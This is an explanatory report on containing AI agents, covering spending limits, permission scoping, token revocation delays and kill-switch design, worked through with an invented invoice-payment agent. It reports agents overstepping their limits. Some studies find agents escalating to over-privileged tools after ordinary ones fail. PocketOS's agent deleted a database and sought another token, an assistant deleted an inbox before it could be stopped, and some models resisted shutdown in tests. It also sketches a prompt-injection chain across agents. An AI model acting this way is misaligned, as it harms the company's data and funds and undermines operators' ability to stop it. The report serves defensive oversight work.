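The largest daily loss occurs if every payment is wrong and the company recovers nothing. In this example, the company's payment account holds €3 million in the morning.

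| Limits in force | Largest loss in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|
| None | €3 million, possibly in one payment |
| €5,000 a payment, at one payment a minute | 480 × €5,000 = €2.4 million |
| The whole policy | €1 million |
| The whole policy, with one dishonest supplier | €10,000 |

The second row assumes one payment a minute, which is only the agent's usual pace. A faulty agent could pay faster and empty the account in 600 payments. The hourly limit applies however fast the agent pays, and it halves the most that could be lost in the first hour, from €300,000 to €150,000.

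A possible loss of €1 million a day is still very large, but the company cannot set the daily limit much lower when the agent has €960,000 of genuine invoices to pay. A €1 million limit covers only 500 average payments, so on a day with 520 invoices the last 20 would wait. The limits on orders and suppliers are therefore more useful than the daily total, because with them in place the company could lose the full €1 million only by wrongly paying at least 100 suppliers, all against open orders.

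### Agents that choose more power than they need

Spare permissions would matter less if agents reliably picked the weakest tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, and any one of the six could complete it. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager, either through the personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or by writing directly to the database. The agent had up to five turns per task, and its first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

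The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Agents used powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

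Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not stop it from using powerful tools unnecessarily. One such method cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use to about 27% of tasks.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 tasks on eight models and found that the original measure misses many uses of powerful tools. It stops counting once the agent has tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18% of tasks on that measure, compared with 87.3% when every use of a powerful tool was counted.

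They then added a label to each tool description, for instance "administer, cost 9/10". On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the label halved early overreach, from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of tasks in which the model used a powerful tool at some point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%, so the label mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Adding an instruction to prefer minimum permissions and to retry at the same level helped much more. The model then completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, though it still used one in 39.3%. A control label giving an irrelevant response time did not reduce overreach on any model, so the content of the privilege label mattered.

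Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached early in only 1.5% of tasks but completed just 19.9%, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once and then stopped to report the failure. For a payment agent, stopping too soon is probably better than overreaching.

The exact rates should be treated with caution, because Llama-3.1-8B overreached in 55.9% of tasks in the first study and 12.9% in the second, and both studies simulated every tool. The models tested were also not the newest. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but did not test it as an agent. The overall pattern is more convincing than the rates, partly because another benchmark, *FORTIS* (2026), found similar results. It identified two recurring behaviors with no attacker involved. Given several items to handle, models picked a tool that covers everything when they could have used a narrow one repeatedly. When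 a narrow tool lacked an optional feature, they chose a more powerful one.

Giving the invoice agent a database tool it doesn't need is dangerous even if nobody tells the agent to use it. The payment system will eventually time out, and the agent may well look for another way to pay, including through the database.

### Narrowing access while the agent runs

A fixed policy suits the invoice agent but not a general office assistant, so researchers have built systems that decide what an agent can access while the agent is working.

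AgenTRIM, Progent and MiniScope narrow access at different points. AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step. Progent checks each tool call and its inputs against a written policy, which it can tighten automatically but can loosen only with approval. MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy, selects those that cover the agent's proposed plan, and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. A check on inputs, such as Progent's, depends on the policy's author understanding what each tool really does. MiniScope depends on how finely the underlying service divides its permissions. If the service offers only "read all mail", MiniScope cannot limit the agent to reading one message.

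*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests another design in detail. The system grants a permission only if three checks outside the agent's control all allow it. The first is a fixed limit on each department's permissions. The second is a small language model that reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

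Noyan trained the small model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100. He gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so that an agent with all 15 scores 31 points. The department ceiling alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. Adding the task model raised that to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Adding the combination rules made no further measurable difference.

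Narrowing access by task removed about three times as much risk as narrowing it by department. But the score counts a permission as removed even if the task needed it, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. In the combined system, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. With only 100 tasks, the true rate could be about eight points higher or lower. Noyan had set two targets beforehand: fewer than 10% of tasks lacking a needed permission, and an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten granted permissions should be ones the task needs. No setting met both targets. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that he tried in place of the small one, left only 11% of tasks short of a permission at its standard setting, but it granted more unneeded permissions.

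Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would instead ration access through a budget that refills over time. Their agent starts with a small baseline of access and can spend from the budget to borrow more, within bounds its owner has set. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The amount spent also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. It is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the combination the agent already holds. Under the rule against mixing outside text, sensitive data and an outward channel, an agent with one of the three spends 1.5 times the base amount, and an agent with two spends 3 times. The system refuses the third outright.

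They have not tested this design, but the labelling experiment comes close to testing one part of it. Showing a price affected the order in which most agents tried their tools more than whether they escalated. The budget and the outright refusals look more promising because they do not rely on the agent's good behaviour.

### What narrow access costs

Access restrictions can block legitimate actions. Blocking a valid invoice payment might mean an annoyed supplier and a small late fee, which is much less harmful than a fraudulent payment. But if an assistant fails at nearly a quarter of its tasks, people will ask the IT department to switch the restrictions off. How much the restrictions interfere with legitimate work depends a lot on the design. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool in its own compartment, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent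 and wrongly blocked up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. Their own system, SEAGENT, avoided most of these problems, though they designed both the system and the comparison.

Wrongly refusing an agent access can also push it towards a more harmful action. The two studies of tool choice used temporary errors, not refusals, but an agent may treat both as obstacles. PocketOS's agent deleted the database after running into a credential problem. Restricting one route while leaving a more powerful one open could therefore make an agent more dangerous.

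Most of the delay comes from human review. Noyan cites published timings of 0.6 to 1 second before Claude Haiku 4.5 starts to answer, and often less for a small model on the company's own machines. That is fast enough for an agent that makes one payment a minute. But if 5% of the invoices fall outside the policy, a clerk has 24 a day to review, which takes two hours at five minutes each. An invoice that arrives after the clerk has gone home waits until morning.

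Asking a person for approval more often soon stops working. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, but someone who has clicked "yes" thirteen times in a row is unlikely to study the fourteenth request closely. This is called approval fatigue, and it is the main argument for sending the clerk 24 unusual invoices instead of all 480. The company could also occasionally include a fake invoice to check whether the clerk catches it.

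The last drawback, which applies only to systems that derive permissions from the request, is that anyone who can influence the request can influence the permissions. Noyan says his task model will grant too much if someone has tampered with the task description, but he cannot say how often, because all 600 of his tasks were legitimate. If an attacker fools the model completely, the department ceiling still holds, but that leaves about 22 of the 31 points exposed. The combination rules make a difference only in that situation. They cut the ceilings of three of the six departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that the rules should apply when an agent tries to use a forbidden combination, not before it starts, but he has not tested that version.

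Another system, Conseca, reduces the problem by deriving its policy only from context that its designers marked as trusted. The invoice agent avoids the problem because its policy does not depend on anything in the request. A company with a repetitive task should probably write the policy by hand and keep systems that derive policies, such as Conseca, for general assistants.

### Limiting what an agent decides

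Even a well-written list of permissions covers one agent at a time, so a reviewer can find each permission harmless and miss what the agents can do together. Suppose the invented company also has an agent that approves new suppliers after reading notes in their files, and that the invoice agent is allowed to write those notes. Neither agent can both approve a supplier and pay it. But a planted instruction could lead the invoice agent to write a favorable note about a fraudster, the supplier agent to approve the fraudster, and the invoice agent to pay.

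In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is not enough for agents. He would ask both what an agent can access and what authority results when its permissions combine with those of every agent it can influence. He calls the goal of limiting this combined authority *least autonomy*.

Parisel's method maps which agents can influence others. If two agents can message each other, or one can write where the other reads, Parisel measures how far apart their actions lie in the company's structure. Two actions whose only common unit is the whole company score 1/2, two in the same department score 1/8, and two in the same team score 1/32. He multiplies the score by a factor between 1 and 2 to account for sensitive data or approval powers. If the pair's largest score reaches a threshold chosen by the company, the map gets an arrow from the first agent to the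 second. An agent's effective autonomy includes everything that it and the agents it can reach along the arrows can do.

In the example, the invoice agent makes payments from finance and the supplier agent reads files in purchasing, so the pair scores at least 1/2. With a threshold of 1/2, the map shows an arrow between the two agents, and a reviewer would see that the invoice agent can in effect help create the suppliers it pays. The company could remove the arrow by revoking the permission to write notes.

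This work is theoretical, with a worked illustration but no experiment. An arrow shows only that influence is possible, and Parisel treats every messaging channel as two-way, so a company with many agents that message one another might end up with arrows between nearly all of them. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that watch for forbidden sequences across agents while they run, which would raise fewer false alarms but catch only the sequences that someone thought to forbid. The map is probably most useful for finding agents that approve things for one another, which a review of individual permissions can easily miss.

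A company can also limit an agent's choices without changing its access. The invoice agent doesn't need to choose the bank account, the payment date or whether to split a bill, because ordinary software can decide all three. The model then only has to read the invoice and match it to an order, which ordinary software does badly. The Five Eyes agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop the process.

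For the decisions that remain, they recommend giving the agent little independence at first and adding more as the evidence comes in. They also recommend taking independence away after failures and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The invoice agent might spend its first month only proposing payments for a clerk to approve, and its second paying bills of up to €1,000 on its own. At one payment a minute, that limit caps the daily loss at €480,000. Before raising the limit to €5,000, the company could use the clerk's corrections from those two months to measure the agent's error rate on the company's invoices.

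## Granting access that expires and can be withdrawn

The invoice agent's limit has been raised to €5,000, so it now pays most bills without a clerk. At 10:00 a.m., the finance manager decides something is wrong and asks for the agent's access to be cut. An administrator clicks "revoke" and the identity service reports success. But the agent pays more suppliers at 10:01 and 10:02, and it may still be making payments at 10:50.

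The click changed a record only in the identity service, which issued the agent's token, so the payment system can still accept the token without anything having malfunctioned. Residual validity is the time a credential keeps working after someone orders its revocation. It can range from zero to more than a day, depending mainly on how the accepting system checks the credential. It does not include the time the manager took to notice the problem.

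### Five ways for an agent to hold access

Most agents get their tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and resource servers accept them. In the invented company, the identity service is the authorisation server and the payment system is a resource server.

A self-contained token carries the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time, signed by the authorisation server. The payment system checks the signature and expiry time and reads the permissions without contacting that server. This is fast, but it also explains the payments after 10:00. A 60-minute token issued at 9:50 works until 10:50, even if an administrator revokes the agent's access before then. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, issues tokens of this kind. According to *Token Theft in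 Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security firm ERNW, an access token can normally keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes access.

A reference token is a string that means nothing by itself, so the payment system has to look it up. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how the payment system proves its identity to the authorisation server and sends it the string. If the token is valid, the server replies that it is active, usually adding its scope and expiry time. After a revocation, the server replies only that the token is inactive, and the agent's next payment fails. But the payment system may store a reply and reuse it to save traffic. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work while the stored reply is in use, which is the same problem Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembered checks.

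A refresh token lets an agent work all day on access tokens that each last an hour. The agent sends it only to the authorisation server, which returns a new access token. Revoking the refresh token stops the renewals, but the current access token may keep working until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Revoking only the access token is worse, because the standard allows the server to leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token.

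A static key, such as a password in a configuration file, works until someone revokes it. If the system that accepts the key checks it against a list, deleting the key from that list takes effect at the next call. But several agents often share one key, so an administrator may hesitate to delete it because that would stop all of them. Microsoft warns that shared secrets make revocation "slow and incomplete".

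A tool gateway can hold the credential so that the agent never has it. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway checks that the agent is on its list of permitted agents before making the call with its own key. If an administrator removes the agent from that list at 10:00, the gateway rejects a payment requested at 10:01, but the key stays valid for other programs. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version called SUDP, in which a user approves a standard description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

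The gateway resembles a technique from capability systems. A capability, the kind of reference that Hardy recommended, works for whoever holds it, so an owner who wants to revoke access to a file would have to find every copy. In the 1970s, designers solved this by giving the borrower a reference to an intermediary instead of to the file. The intermediary forwarded requests until the owner cut its link to the file, and then every copy of the borrower's reference stopped working. If each borrower had a separate intermediary, the owner could cut off one borrower without affecting the others.

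This works only if the gateway is the only route to the file. A gateway can't block a call that bypasses it, such as the one PocketOS's agent made with a stray token.

### What the revocation standard does not do

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the OAuth revocation standard for a program that asks the authorisation server to revoke its own token, for instance because the user has logged out or uninstalled the program. The server refuses a request to revoke a token that it issued to a different program. The invoice agent's harness could therefore request revocation of the agent's token, but the finance manager would have to use the server's own administrative controls. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that the standard isn't generally intended to counter token theft and abuse.

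The server's success message is also easy to misread. The server reports success even for a token it doesn't recognise, because an invalid token needs no revoking. An administrator's script that sends the wrong string would get the same response as one that sends the right one. If the server is temporarily unavailable, the program has to treat the token as still active and try again later.

For self-contained tokens, the standard left the authorisation server a choice between issuing short-lived tokens and notifying resource servers of each revocation through a channel that nobody had yet standardised. ERNW mentions a later proposal for a published list of revoked tokens that resource servers could check, but the draft expired without becoming a standard.

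### Sending the news to the systems that accept the token

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) is a standard for these notifications. It defines messages that one system sends another when something relevant to access changes, for example when a session ends, a user's role changes, someone replaces a credential, or an assessed risk rises from low to high. The standard covers "human or robotic users", so the user in a message could be an agent.

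Each message can include both the time of the event and the time of the message, so the receiver can calculate the delay. In the specification's sample messages, the two times are 168 seconds apart. These figures are only illustrative, but a delay that long would allow the invoice agent to make two or three more payments.

Microsoft bases its continuous access evaluation on this standard. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID sends an event to the participating services, such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The next time a program presents a token for that user, a service that has received the event refuses the token, even if it hasn't expired, and sends the program back to Entra ID. Entra ID then evaluates all the conditions again and makes the user log in.

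Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but says that the events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Services enforce network location rules instantly. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to take effect, though Microsoft has shortened this to two hours in some cases. These delays matter for agents because removing an agent from a "Payments" group seems like a natural way to stop it from making payments. Microsoft says that explicitly revoking the user's sessions makes the new policy apply immediately.

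ERNW timed revocation by triggering each documented event three times on four services and trying the token every ten seconds until the service rejected it. SharePoint Online and Teams mostly rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset, and Microsoft Graph, the common interface to data in Microsoft's cloud, took from seconds to several minutes. Three measurements are too few for a reliable average, but all the delays were much shorter than an hour.

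The bigger problem is limited coverage. ERNW could inspect tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found support in 33 of them, about 4.5%. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, where customers keep data and secrets, showed no sign of support. A program must also request a covered token each time, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly didn't. No public interface lets other companies' services take part directly.

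Continuous access evaluation covers agents less fully than people if the agents run under an application's identity. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that it applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, a common type whose credentials Microsoft looks after. Access is revoked when the application's identity is disabled, deleted or found to be at high risk. An administrator can also mark an application as compromised, which should cut it off quickly, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that this happens only if the application requested the right kind of token.

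There is some evidence that deleting an identity has not always been enough to cut off access. In michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, an administrator deleted an application's identity and could still use its token for up to 24 hours after the token was issued. This was one person's undated test, so Microsoft may have fixed the problem since. But if the invented company used Entra ID, its payment system would receive no events, and the agent's token would work until it expired.

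### Making a valid credential useless

AWS evaluates the permissions behind a temporary credential at every request, so a customer can take away everything the credential allows while leaving it valid. This largely explains an apparent contradiction between two AWS pages. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that temporary credentials "cannot be revoked" once issued, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* states that customers can revoke them, but must also change permissions.

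In AWS, a program usually gets temporary credentials by taking on a role, which is a named set of permissions. An administrator who clicks "Revoke active sessions" attaches a rule to that role. According to AWS, the rule denies all access to sessions that were active when the administrator clicked. AWS identifies those sessions by checking whether their credentials were issued before the time given in the rule.

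AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that when a role's sessions are revoked, everyone currently using the role loses access and may lose unsaved work. If the invoice agent shares a role with a payroll program, stopping the agent also stops payroll, so the agent should have its own role. Revocation doesn't affect sessions that start later, so an agent that can still take on the role can start a new one. It also doesn't block long-term keys because, as AWS explains, requests signed with them carry no issue time to check.

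Without such a rule, an AWS customer may have to wait hours for credentials to expire. Role sessions last one hour by default, and customers can extend them to 12 hours. AWS says other temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours.

### What the delay costs

The invoice agent pays one bill a minute, so after a revocation order it makes one more payment for each minute its access remains valid. The table shows the most payments it could make under each arrangement, at an average of €2,000 each.

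| What the payment system accepts | Longest residual validity | Further payments | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 28-hour self-contained token, with no event messages | 28 hours | 720 | €1.44 million |
| A 60-minute self-contained token, with no event messages | 60 minutes | 60 | €120,000 |
| A longer token, with event messages that take up to 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 | €30,000 |
| A 5-minute self-contained token | 5 minutes | 5 | €10,000 |
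| A reference token, with replies stored for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | €10,000 |
| A reference token looked up at every call, or a gateway | Seconds | 0 or 1 | €2,000 at most |
| Any access token, if the refresh token still works | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The agent works eight hours a day, so the 28-hour token covers at most 12 working hours. If the token lasts from 9:00 on Monday to 13:00 on Tuesday, the agent can make 480 payments on the first day and 240 on the second. Microsoft's tokens can last this long in sessions that use continuous access evaluation, where event messages are supposed to end them early. ERNW found such long-lived tokens in only 7 of the 33 services that supported the mechanism. It also found that setting any sign-in frequency returned the lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes.

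The average delay is half the token's lifetime, because a manager is equally likely to give the order at any point in it. A 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for €60,000 of payments, and a 5-minute token has two and a half minutes left, enough for €5,000. This assumes that the harness waits for a token to expire before replacing it, but many programs renew early to be safe. If the harness replaces its 60-minute token every 30 minutes, the current token always has between 30 and 60 minutes left, and the average exposure rises to €90,000.

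These figures count all payments, including correct ones. If the agent misreads one invoice in ten, about €6,000 of an average €60,000 is paid wrongly, and the company will probably recover some of it. If a fraudster controls the agent, every payment might be wrong and close to the €5,000 limit, but the hourly limit of €150,000 still applies, whatever token the agent presents. Spending limits therefore complement revocation by capping payments during the minutes before it takes effect.

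Expiry also works when nobody has noticed a problem. Silverlock recommends that an agent's credential expire no later than the agent's task, which often takes only minutes. Renewal rechecks the original limits and cannot extend the task's maximum life. For the invoice agent, the harness could renew 5-minute tokens until 17:00. A token stolen in the evening would then be useless, and an agent that the company has forgotten about would lose its access the same day.

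### What faster revocation costs

Shorter tokens and more frequent lookups create more work for the authorisation server. The extra work is trivial for a single invoice agent, which needs eight 60-minute tokens or 96 five-minute tokens a day. If the document store, the purchasing system and the payment system each look up its token for every invoice, they make 1,440 lookups a day. But a large company with 10,000 agents, each making one call a second, would send its authorisation server 10,000 lookups a second. ERNW reports that Microsoft doesn't offer lookups in Entra ID because it considers an extra round trip for every call too much overhead. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes, which it calls a "blunt object", and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

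The reliability problem arises because agents depend on the authorisation server. Suppose the server goes down for half an hour. With a 60-minute token, the invoice agent has about an even chance of working through the outage, because its token may have more than 30 minutes left. With a 5-minute token it stops within five minutes, and with a lookup at every call it stops immediately. Every other agent and employee who relies on the server stops too. Event messages are attractive partly because they let Microsoft issue longer-lived tokens and still cancel them early.

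When the payment system can't check whether the agent still has access, it can fail closed and refuse payments, or fail open and allow them. If it fails closed, a half-hour outage delays 30 invoices worth €60,000, which the agent can pay later that day. If it fails open, payments aren't delayed. But an agent whose access the manager revoked just before the outage can still make up to 30 payments, and anyone able to cause an outage could use it to restore revoked access.

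For payments, failing closed is clearly better. The choice is less clear for an agent whose absence does harm, such as one that monitors the temperature in a vaccine store. It can also differ between operations of the same agent. The company might let the invoice agent keep reading invoices for 15 minutes on a stored reply but refuse payments at once. A time limit caps the risk. Failing open for five minutes and then closed would expose at most €10,000 in payments, and the agent would keep working through most brief network faults.

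Silverlock requires the shared system behind his proposed controls to fail closed. To check that a new restriction has reached every component, the harness withholds protected data from an agent until each enforcement point has cleared its stored decisions and acknowledged the restriction. Using the same method for revocation would give the administrator in the example much stronger confirmation than the identity service's success message does. However, one unreachable component can hold up the whole task, and Silverlock gives no measurements of how often that would happen.

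### Delegated access further down the chain

The invoice agent might ask a second agent to find missing delivery records and give it a token for the purchasing system. If the administrator then revokes the invoice agent's token, the second agent can keep working. Zhou and Zhang list this among the main difficulties in controlling agents' access, along with stored results that remain after access to their source ends, and retries of operations whose outcome is unknown. Revocation also doesn't recall a payment order that the bank has already received, or stop the agent's process, which requires a separate control.

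In the OAuth standard, Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that when someone revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all those based on the same original grant. This works within one authorisation server, but it doesn't cancel a token that another company's server issued in exchange for one of those access tokens.

Delays can also add up along a chain of agents. Suppose each server accepts the previous agent's 60-minute token by its signature alone and issues a new 60-minute token to the next agent. The second agent could get its token 59 minutes after the first, and the third 59 minutes after that. The third agent's token would then expire 178 minutes after the first agent's was issued. If the administrator revoked access at the start, the order would not take full effect for nearly three hours. A rule that no delegated token may outlast the token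 it came from would make every token in the chain expire within the first hour.

Cancelling all downstream access can remove too much, because agents often work for several others. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records delegations as a graph and can revoke single links. An agent keeps its access as long as an independent path of authorisation remains. If the purchasing department also uses the agent that tracks down delivery records, that agent can still work for purchasing after its link to the invoice agent is cut. The administrator should check that this is intended, because an agent that has itself gone wrong needs all its links cut.

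### Copied secrets and outside issuers

Revoking a credential does not disable other credentials that someone copied while it worked. The theft of tokens from Drift, a chat product for sales websites, shows how far this problem can spread. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores client and sales records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens for those accounts. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations.

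According to Google's threat researchers, the thieves copied data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, 12 days after the thieves' first known use of Drift's tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of its active access and refresh tokens. That closed the connection for every customer at once. But the thieves had searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys, which customers had sometimes put in support messages. Those kept working until each customer found and replaced them. On 28 August, Google widened its warning beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

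Even a perfect revocation protocol would have saved only minutes out of 12 days. Narrower tokens would have limited what the thieves could copy, and tokens bound to a key that Drift kept elsewhere might have been useless to them. Customers who had kept secrets out of support messages had much less to replace.

Some services make copied secrets easier to find and cancel. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* announces automated revocation and tokens in a format that scanners can recognise. GitHub administrators responding to an incident previously had to cancel all of a user's credentials at once, but they can now cancel a single type, such as personal access tokens, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026). This should make them quicker to act on a suspicion, since a false alarm now interrupts less work.

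An organisation can also hold keys that it cannot cancel with its own systems. PocketOS's agent used a token from Railway, so disabling the agent's account at PocketOS would not have cancelled the token. Somebody had to delete it at Railway. The same applies to the key a company uses to access a paid language model. Deleting the company's copy stops its own agent, but a thief's copy works until the issuer cancels the key.

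In the invented company, the most valuable key of this kind is the one its payment system uses at the bank. The agent never sees this key, and revoking the agent's token does not disable it. Anyone who copied it could send payment orders without passing any of the company's checks, and only the bank could stop them. The company should ask the bank in advance whom to call outside office hours, what proof of identity the bank will want and how long cancellation takes. If cancellation takes two hours, the company should count that time as the key's residual validity.

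## Designing the kill switch

Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't stop the agent. Its process can keep retrying a refused payment, try another key or hand the work to a second agent whose access still works. A kill switch has to stop the process, disable every key it can use and halt any work it has handed to other agents, whether or not the agent cooperates.

### Why telling the agent to stop is not enough

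Nobody should rely on typing "stop" to halt an agent, even though it is the simplest method. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a Meta AI safety researcher watched OpenClaw, an assistant that answers emails and organises files, delete her inbox before she could stop it. It is unclear from this brief account whether the agent disregarded her instructions or worked faster than she could intervene. Either would be a serious problem for someone whose only control is a chat window.

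An instruction to stop is just more text, and the model receives it only when the harness next calls the model. A tool that is deleting 500 emails may finish before then. The model might then take "stop" to mean only the current step. In a long session, the harness may shorten earlier text to make room, and the instruction can be lost. In tests, some models have resisted shutdown. Even if a model complies and stops asking for tools, that doesn't revoke its credentials, cancel its schedules or stop the other agents it has started.

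Asking an agent to stop is worthwhile, because an agent that complies can finish its current step cleanly. But the company also needs a control that works if the agent ignores the request.

### What has to stop

An agent at work consists of more than one running program. The table shows what could continue in the invented company if the kill switch missed one part of the agent.

| If the stop leaves out | What can carry on |
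|---|---|
| The running process | The harness keeps retrying, and may find a key that nobody revoked |
| Sub-agents | The agent that looks for delivery records keeps searching the purchasing system |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | Waiting payments go out on the hour, and a new run starts the next morning |
| Relaunch | The server's restart software treats the stop as a crash and starts a fresh copy |
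| Credentials | Another copy of the agent, or a thief with its token, keeps paying |
| Network access | The agent sends supplier data to any outside address it can reach |
| Calls to the model | A copy running elsewhere keeps choosing actions, at the company's expense |

The queue is probably the easiest to overlook. If the hourly limit is holding back ten average payments when the manager stops the agent at 10:50, the payment system will still send €20,000 to the bank at 11:00, because each payment has passed its checks and the system receives no signal that the agent has been stopped.

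NIST heard a similar concern at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk identifies the resulting report as NIST Internal Report 8621. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating the computer an agent runs on may not prevent further unauthorised activity, because agents can use many tools and connected services. The report lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas that need more attention. The warning reflects practitioners' views rather than measurements, but it is plausible given the table. Taking the invoice agent's server off the network would not stop the queue, a copied token or a sub-agent on another server.

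Somebody has to find all these parts before an emergency. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they include mapping and restricting the ways an agent's activity could persist, such as relaunching or planting code that reopens access later. For the invoice agent, the map might be one page listing its server, its two sub-agents, its morning schedule, the payment queue and every key it can use.

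### The order of a full stop

If the company has decided to shut the invoice agent down completely, this order would work well:

1. The tool gateway refuses every call from the agent and its sub-agents. This takes effect at the next call.
2. An administrator turns off automatic restart, suspends the agent's schedules and holds its queued payments.
3. The operating system freezes the agent's process and its sub-agents, which halts them without erasing their working memory.
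4. The identity service revokes their tokens, including refresh tokens, and outside issuers cancel any other keys, such as the one for the model.
5. The network blocks the agent's server, apart from the connection that investigators use.
6. Investigators copy the working memory, the logs and the settings.
7. The operating system ends the processes.

Ending the process first erases the agent's working memory, and restart software may launch a new copy within seconds. The administrator therefore freezes the process instead, after turning off the restart software, which can treat a frozen process as a crashed one.

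Revoking credentials first is better, and Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from a risk-modelling company, lists it before freezing the software that coordinates the agents and cutting outbound traffic. However, a revoked credential may keep working for a time, a problem that refusing the agent's requests at the gateway avoids. Both methods leave the agent running, and it may look for a way around the block, as PocketOS's agent did when it met an obstacle and searched for another token. The freeze should therefore follow within seconds. One script should run at least the first three steps, because a person under pressure will probably forget one.

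The order of the steps should depend on the threat. If a thief has copied the token, freezing the company's own agent won't stop the thief, so revocation should come first. If the agent is sending confidential records to an outside address, the network block is most urgent.

### Milder ways to intervene

A full stop is often more than the problem requires. In slides for a NIST workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) warns that customers improvise containment during an incident, and that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. In one of its examples, killing an agent corrupts the state of the systems that depend on it. A graded stop gives the company running the agent a series of restrictions, so it can use the mildest one that deals with the problem.

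| Step | What the invoice agent can still do | What the company keeps | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Pay one invoice every five minutes | Some payments, and time to investigate | An average of €24,000 an hour still goes out |
| Read only | Read and match invoices | The preparation for later payments | No payments go out, and the agent could still leak what it reads |
| Approval for every action | Pay when a clerk agrees | Payments that a person has checked | The clerk's time, and some protection if approvals become a reflex |
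| Pause | Nothing | Its working memory and its place in the task | Its credentials still work, and its information goes out of date |
| Isolate | Run, but reach no other system | Evidence, including what it tries next | Work in other systems stays half finished |
| Terminate | Nothing | The rest of the company's systems, free of this process | The working memory, and any evidence that nobody has copied |

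The steps can be combined, and approval for every action almost has to be combined with slowing the agent down. A clerk who needs five minutes to check a payment can check 12 an hour. If the agent proposes 60 an hour, the company would need five clerks, or it could limit the agent to 12 and let the rest wait.

The right step depends on what might be wrong. If the agent has started to misread credit notes as invoices, read-only access prevents further losses, and the matching it has already done may still be useful. If the company suspects that someone is using the agent to steal supplier records, it should isolate the agent straight away, because the thief could still steal them with read-only access.

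When a paused agent resumes, it should also repeat its checks before it submits anything. If it checked an invoice at 10:00 and the company paused it until 15:00, a clerk may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime.

### Why the fastest stop is not always the safest

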